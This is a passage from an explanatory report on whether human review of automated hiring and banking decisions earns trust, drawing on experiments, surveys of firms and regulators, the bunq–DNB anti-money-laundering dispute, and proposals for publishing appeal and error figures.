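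No participant in these experiments lost a job or received a warning letter. Wang and colleagues also presented every safeguard as having no downside, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which safeguards people prefer than of how they would behave.

### A reviewer in name only

Adding a human can probably make a system more acceptable without improving its decisions. In the arrangement that added 25.7 points, the human sees only the applicants the software let through, so nobody can reverse its rejection of a qualified person. Job seekers valued this only 3 points less than an arrangement in which the human could see everyone. The British managers did much the same when they barely looked at their "red" candidates.

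In other experiments, too, people's impressions of a system differed from its performance. People in the *Ties of Trust* study (2025) rated a tool for analysing political texts as more accurate when humans were in the loop. In one group, learning that those humans were data journalists did not raise the rating. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants in one task thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

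Both of those studies concern people who use a system, while *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) covers people subject to a model's decisions. In one part of the experiment, with 328 participants, perceived fairness did not reliably depend on whether the model treated different groups fairly.

Some people may want a human in the loop mainly for appearances. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists several possible roles for that person, including signalling "that some kind of regulatory work has been done". The EDPS does not accept a symbolic gesture as meaningful oversight, because its definition requires the person's involvement to improve the decisions. Even a sincere reviewer can fail to meet that requirement. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, notes that people can make an automated system's results worse, for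 instance by rejecting its suggestions on principle.

Misplaced trust can also hide errors. A customer who believes a person weighed the case carefully has less reason to appeal, so the bank may receive fewer complaints when its review looks better than it is. None of these experiments later told participants that the reviewer approved nearly everything, so it is unclear how much they would still trust the review if they knew.

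### The public, staff and investors

Surveys of the general public are of limited use to a company that wants to know whether people trust its oversight. Answers to questions about trust in AI, such as those in the 2025 survey of many countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, depend heavily on the task people have in mind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers similarly when they assigned or scheduled work, but considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Staff who accept scheduling software may therefore not accept software that flags them for misconduct.

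Surveys taken at one moment cannot show what causes trust. If people in countries with strict AI laws trusted AI more, the laws might have reassured them, or they might already have trusted their institutions, which made such laws easier to pass.

Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of trust. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. In their own sample, though, people rated their intention to apply to such employers at 3.24 out of 5 and the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 150 participants doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply. Employers that use AI may receive plenty of applications simply because people need the jobs.

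Employees who work with a system often know things that customers don't, such as how fast reviewers close cases and what happens to someone who objects. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain, mostly at technology companies that used AI in their core business. Ten described having to take other companies' compliance on faith, and 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts, so the counts do not show how common these views are. A company could learn a lot by asking its reviewers, anonymously, whether they would want their own case to go through the system.

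Investors see even less of individual decisions than customers do. They rely mainly on annual reports, auditors and news of fines, which can arrive years late. TD Bank's auditors knew about its monitoring problems before the public did. The experiments on fairness do not cover investors, who may care more about the size of the next penalty than about fair treatment.

### What firms, suppliers and regulators believe

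The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) compares the views that 352 financial firms, 146 AI suppliers and 130 regulators gave between October 2025 and January 2026.

| View | Firms | Suppliers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque models are among the top risks | 37% | 43% | 56% |
| Loss of human oversight is among the top risks | 55% | 51% | 42% |
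| The regulated firm should be primarily accountable for harm from AI | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Accountability should be joint or shared | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| Accountability should depend on the case | 35% | 39% | 29% |

Regulators were about twice as likely as firms to hold the regulated firm primarily accountable. Financial regulation already makes a bank responsible for the services it provides, even if it bought the software from a supplier. A bank that expects its supplier to share the blame may therefore be disappointed, unless its contract lets it recover some of the cost.

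Regulators and firms also differ on explainability. Among regulators, 79% considered explainable models important or critical to their objectives, but only half of the firms used methods for explaining their models. Another 23% of firms were unsure or said the question did not apply. Suppliers rated 52% of their clients as having little or no expertise with such tools, so some firms probably have explanation software that nobody there can use well.

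Regulators also collect little of the evidence they need to judge whether to trust a firm. Half of them ranked algorithmic bias among the top five risks, but only 5% collected data on discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias in AI, and 59% had no plans to start within two years. Among firms that answered a similar question, 65% did not monitor their models for bias. Without this data, a regulator has to rely largely on a firm's reputation and assurances.

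Participation in the survey was voluntary, and the answers are the organisations' own assessments. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond, and that the data show associations, not causes. If firms with explainable models had better relations with their regulators, the reason might be something other than the explanations, such as larger compliance departments. The gap between 79% and 50% does not measure how far firms fall short, because regulators reported what they considered important and firms reported what they did.

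### bunq and the Dutch central bank

A dispute in the Netherlands shows how hard it can be for a regulator to judge an unfamiliar method. The online bank bunq assumed that new personal customers wanted an ordinary payment account and gave each one a "regular user profile". It then monitored whether the profile still fitted and asked questions where necessary. In 2019, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), issued a formal instruction to bunq. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued that a bank that gives all its personal customers the same profile cannot recognise payments that are unusual for a particular person.

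This concern was reasonable, but the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, did not accept it in its ruling of 18 October 2022. The law required bunq to establish the purpose of an account but did not prescribe how, according to Holland FinTech. Silicon Canals reports that the tribunal also found DNB had not made clear why bunq had to ask existing business customers more about their accounts. DNB therefore could not reject bunq's method merely because it was unusual.

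bunq lost on other points. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* reports that the bank had failed to investigate where customers' funds came from. It had also broken rules on identifying the owners of companies and on stricter checks of politically exposed people, such as senior officials.

DNB and bunq gave the public very different accounts of the ruling. bunq (2022) told its users that it had won "a historic court case" on the use of modern technology. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the breaches DNB had proved. A customer who read only one of these statements would have misjudged how well bunq's controls worked.

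The court ruled on whether DNB had proved its case, not on how much money laundering the method missed. In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies in its money laundering controls between January 2021 and May 2022 (DNB, *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). The earlier case was still in the courts for part of that period. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025 (DNB, *Beslissing op bezwaar*, 2025).

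The fine does not prove that a traditional questionnaire would have worked better. A bank that wants a regulator to accept a new method could run it alongside the old one on a random group of customers and see which finds more confirmed cases. The regulator could then judge the new method by its results as well as its procedure.

### What a company could publish

Outsiders could judge a company's oversight better if it published a few figures about its results. The simplest is coverage, the share of payments or decisions that went through the controls. At TD Bank, coverage would have been about 8%. Publishing a gap that large would invite launderers to use it, so the bank should report it to the regulator at once and to the public after closing it.

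Error rates are harder to compare, because a bank with weak reviewers finds fewer of its own misses and so reports a lower miss rate. Each bank should also publish how many planted test cases its reviewers caught, so readers can correct for the difference. An overall rate gives criminals little help, but a breakdown by type of payment could show them which types are easiest to exploit.

Appeal outcomes would probably interest customers most, since job seekers valued an appeal more than twice as much as an audit. But the number of successful appeals can understate the error rate, because some people who are wrongly refused don't appeal. Suppose the invented bank refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If 100 people appeal and the bank overturns the 40 of those refusals that were wrong, the overturned refusals are 2% of the total, although 10% were wrong. The bank can estimate the remaining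 errors by rechecking a random 250 of the 1,900 refusals that nobody appealed. It would expect to find about 21 errors, which suggests about 160 among all 1,900.

If companies publish appeal results, managers might reject valid appeals, or make appealing harder, to keep the published numbers low. The report should therefore include how many people appealed, how long they waited and what the random recheck found. Companies may also object that publishing the results encourages people to appeal, but this objection is weak when many of the refusals are wrong.

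Audit results matter more to regulators and investors. Companies worry that auditors will soften their findings if everyone can read them, and that a published weakness will attract lawsuits or attackers. Two of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed also described financial pressure on auditors to approve a company's compliance. A company could keep the full report confidential but publish what the auditor examined, who chose and paid the auditor, and how many serious findings there were. It could also publish how many of those findings remained open after the deadline, which would have helped TD Bank's shareholders.

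A disclosure can also lead people to expect more than they will get. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit and tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but according to Wang and colleagues, the rules do not require employers to grant the request. A company that publishes a right to human review should also publish how many people asked for it and how many received it.

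The first company to publish honest error rates may lose customers to competitors that publish nothing. In the hiring experiment, people strongly avoided systems with higher error rates, and a bank that admits that 10% of its rejections were wrong could expect a similar reaction. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to report the same figures, calculated in the same way.
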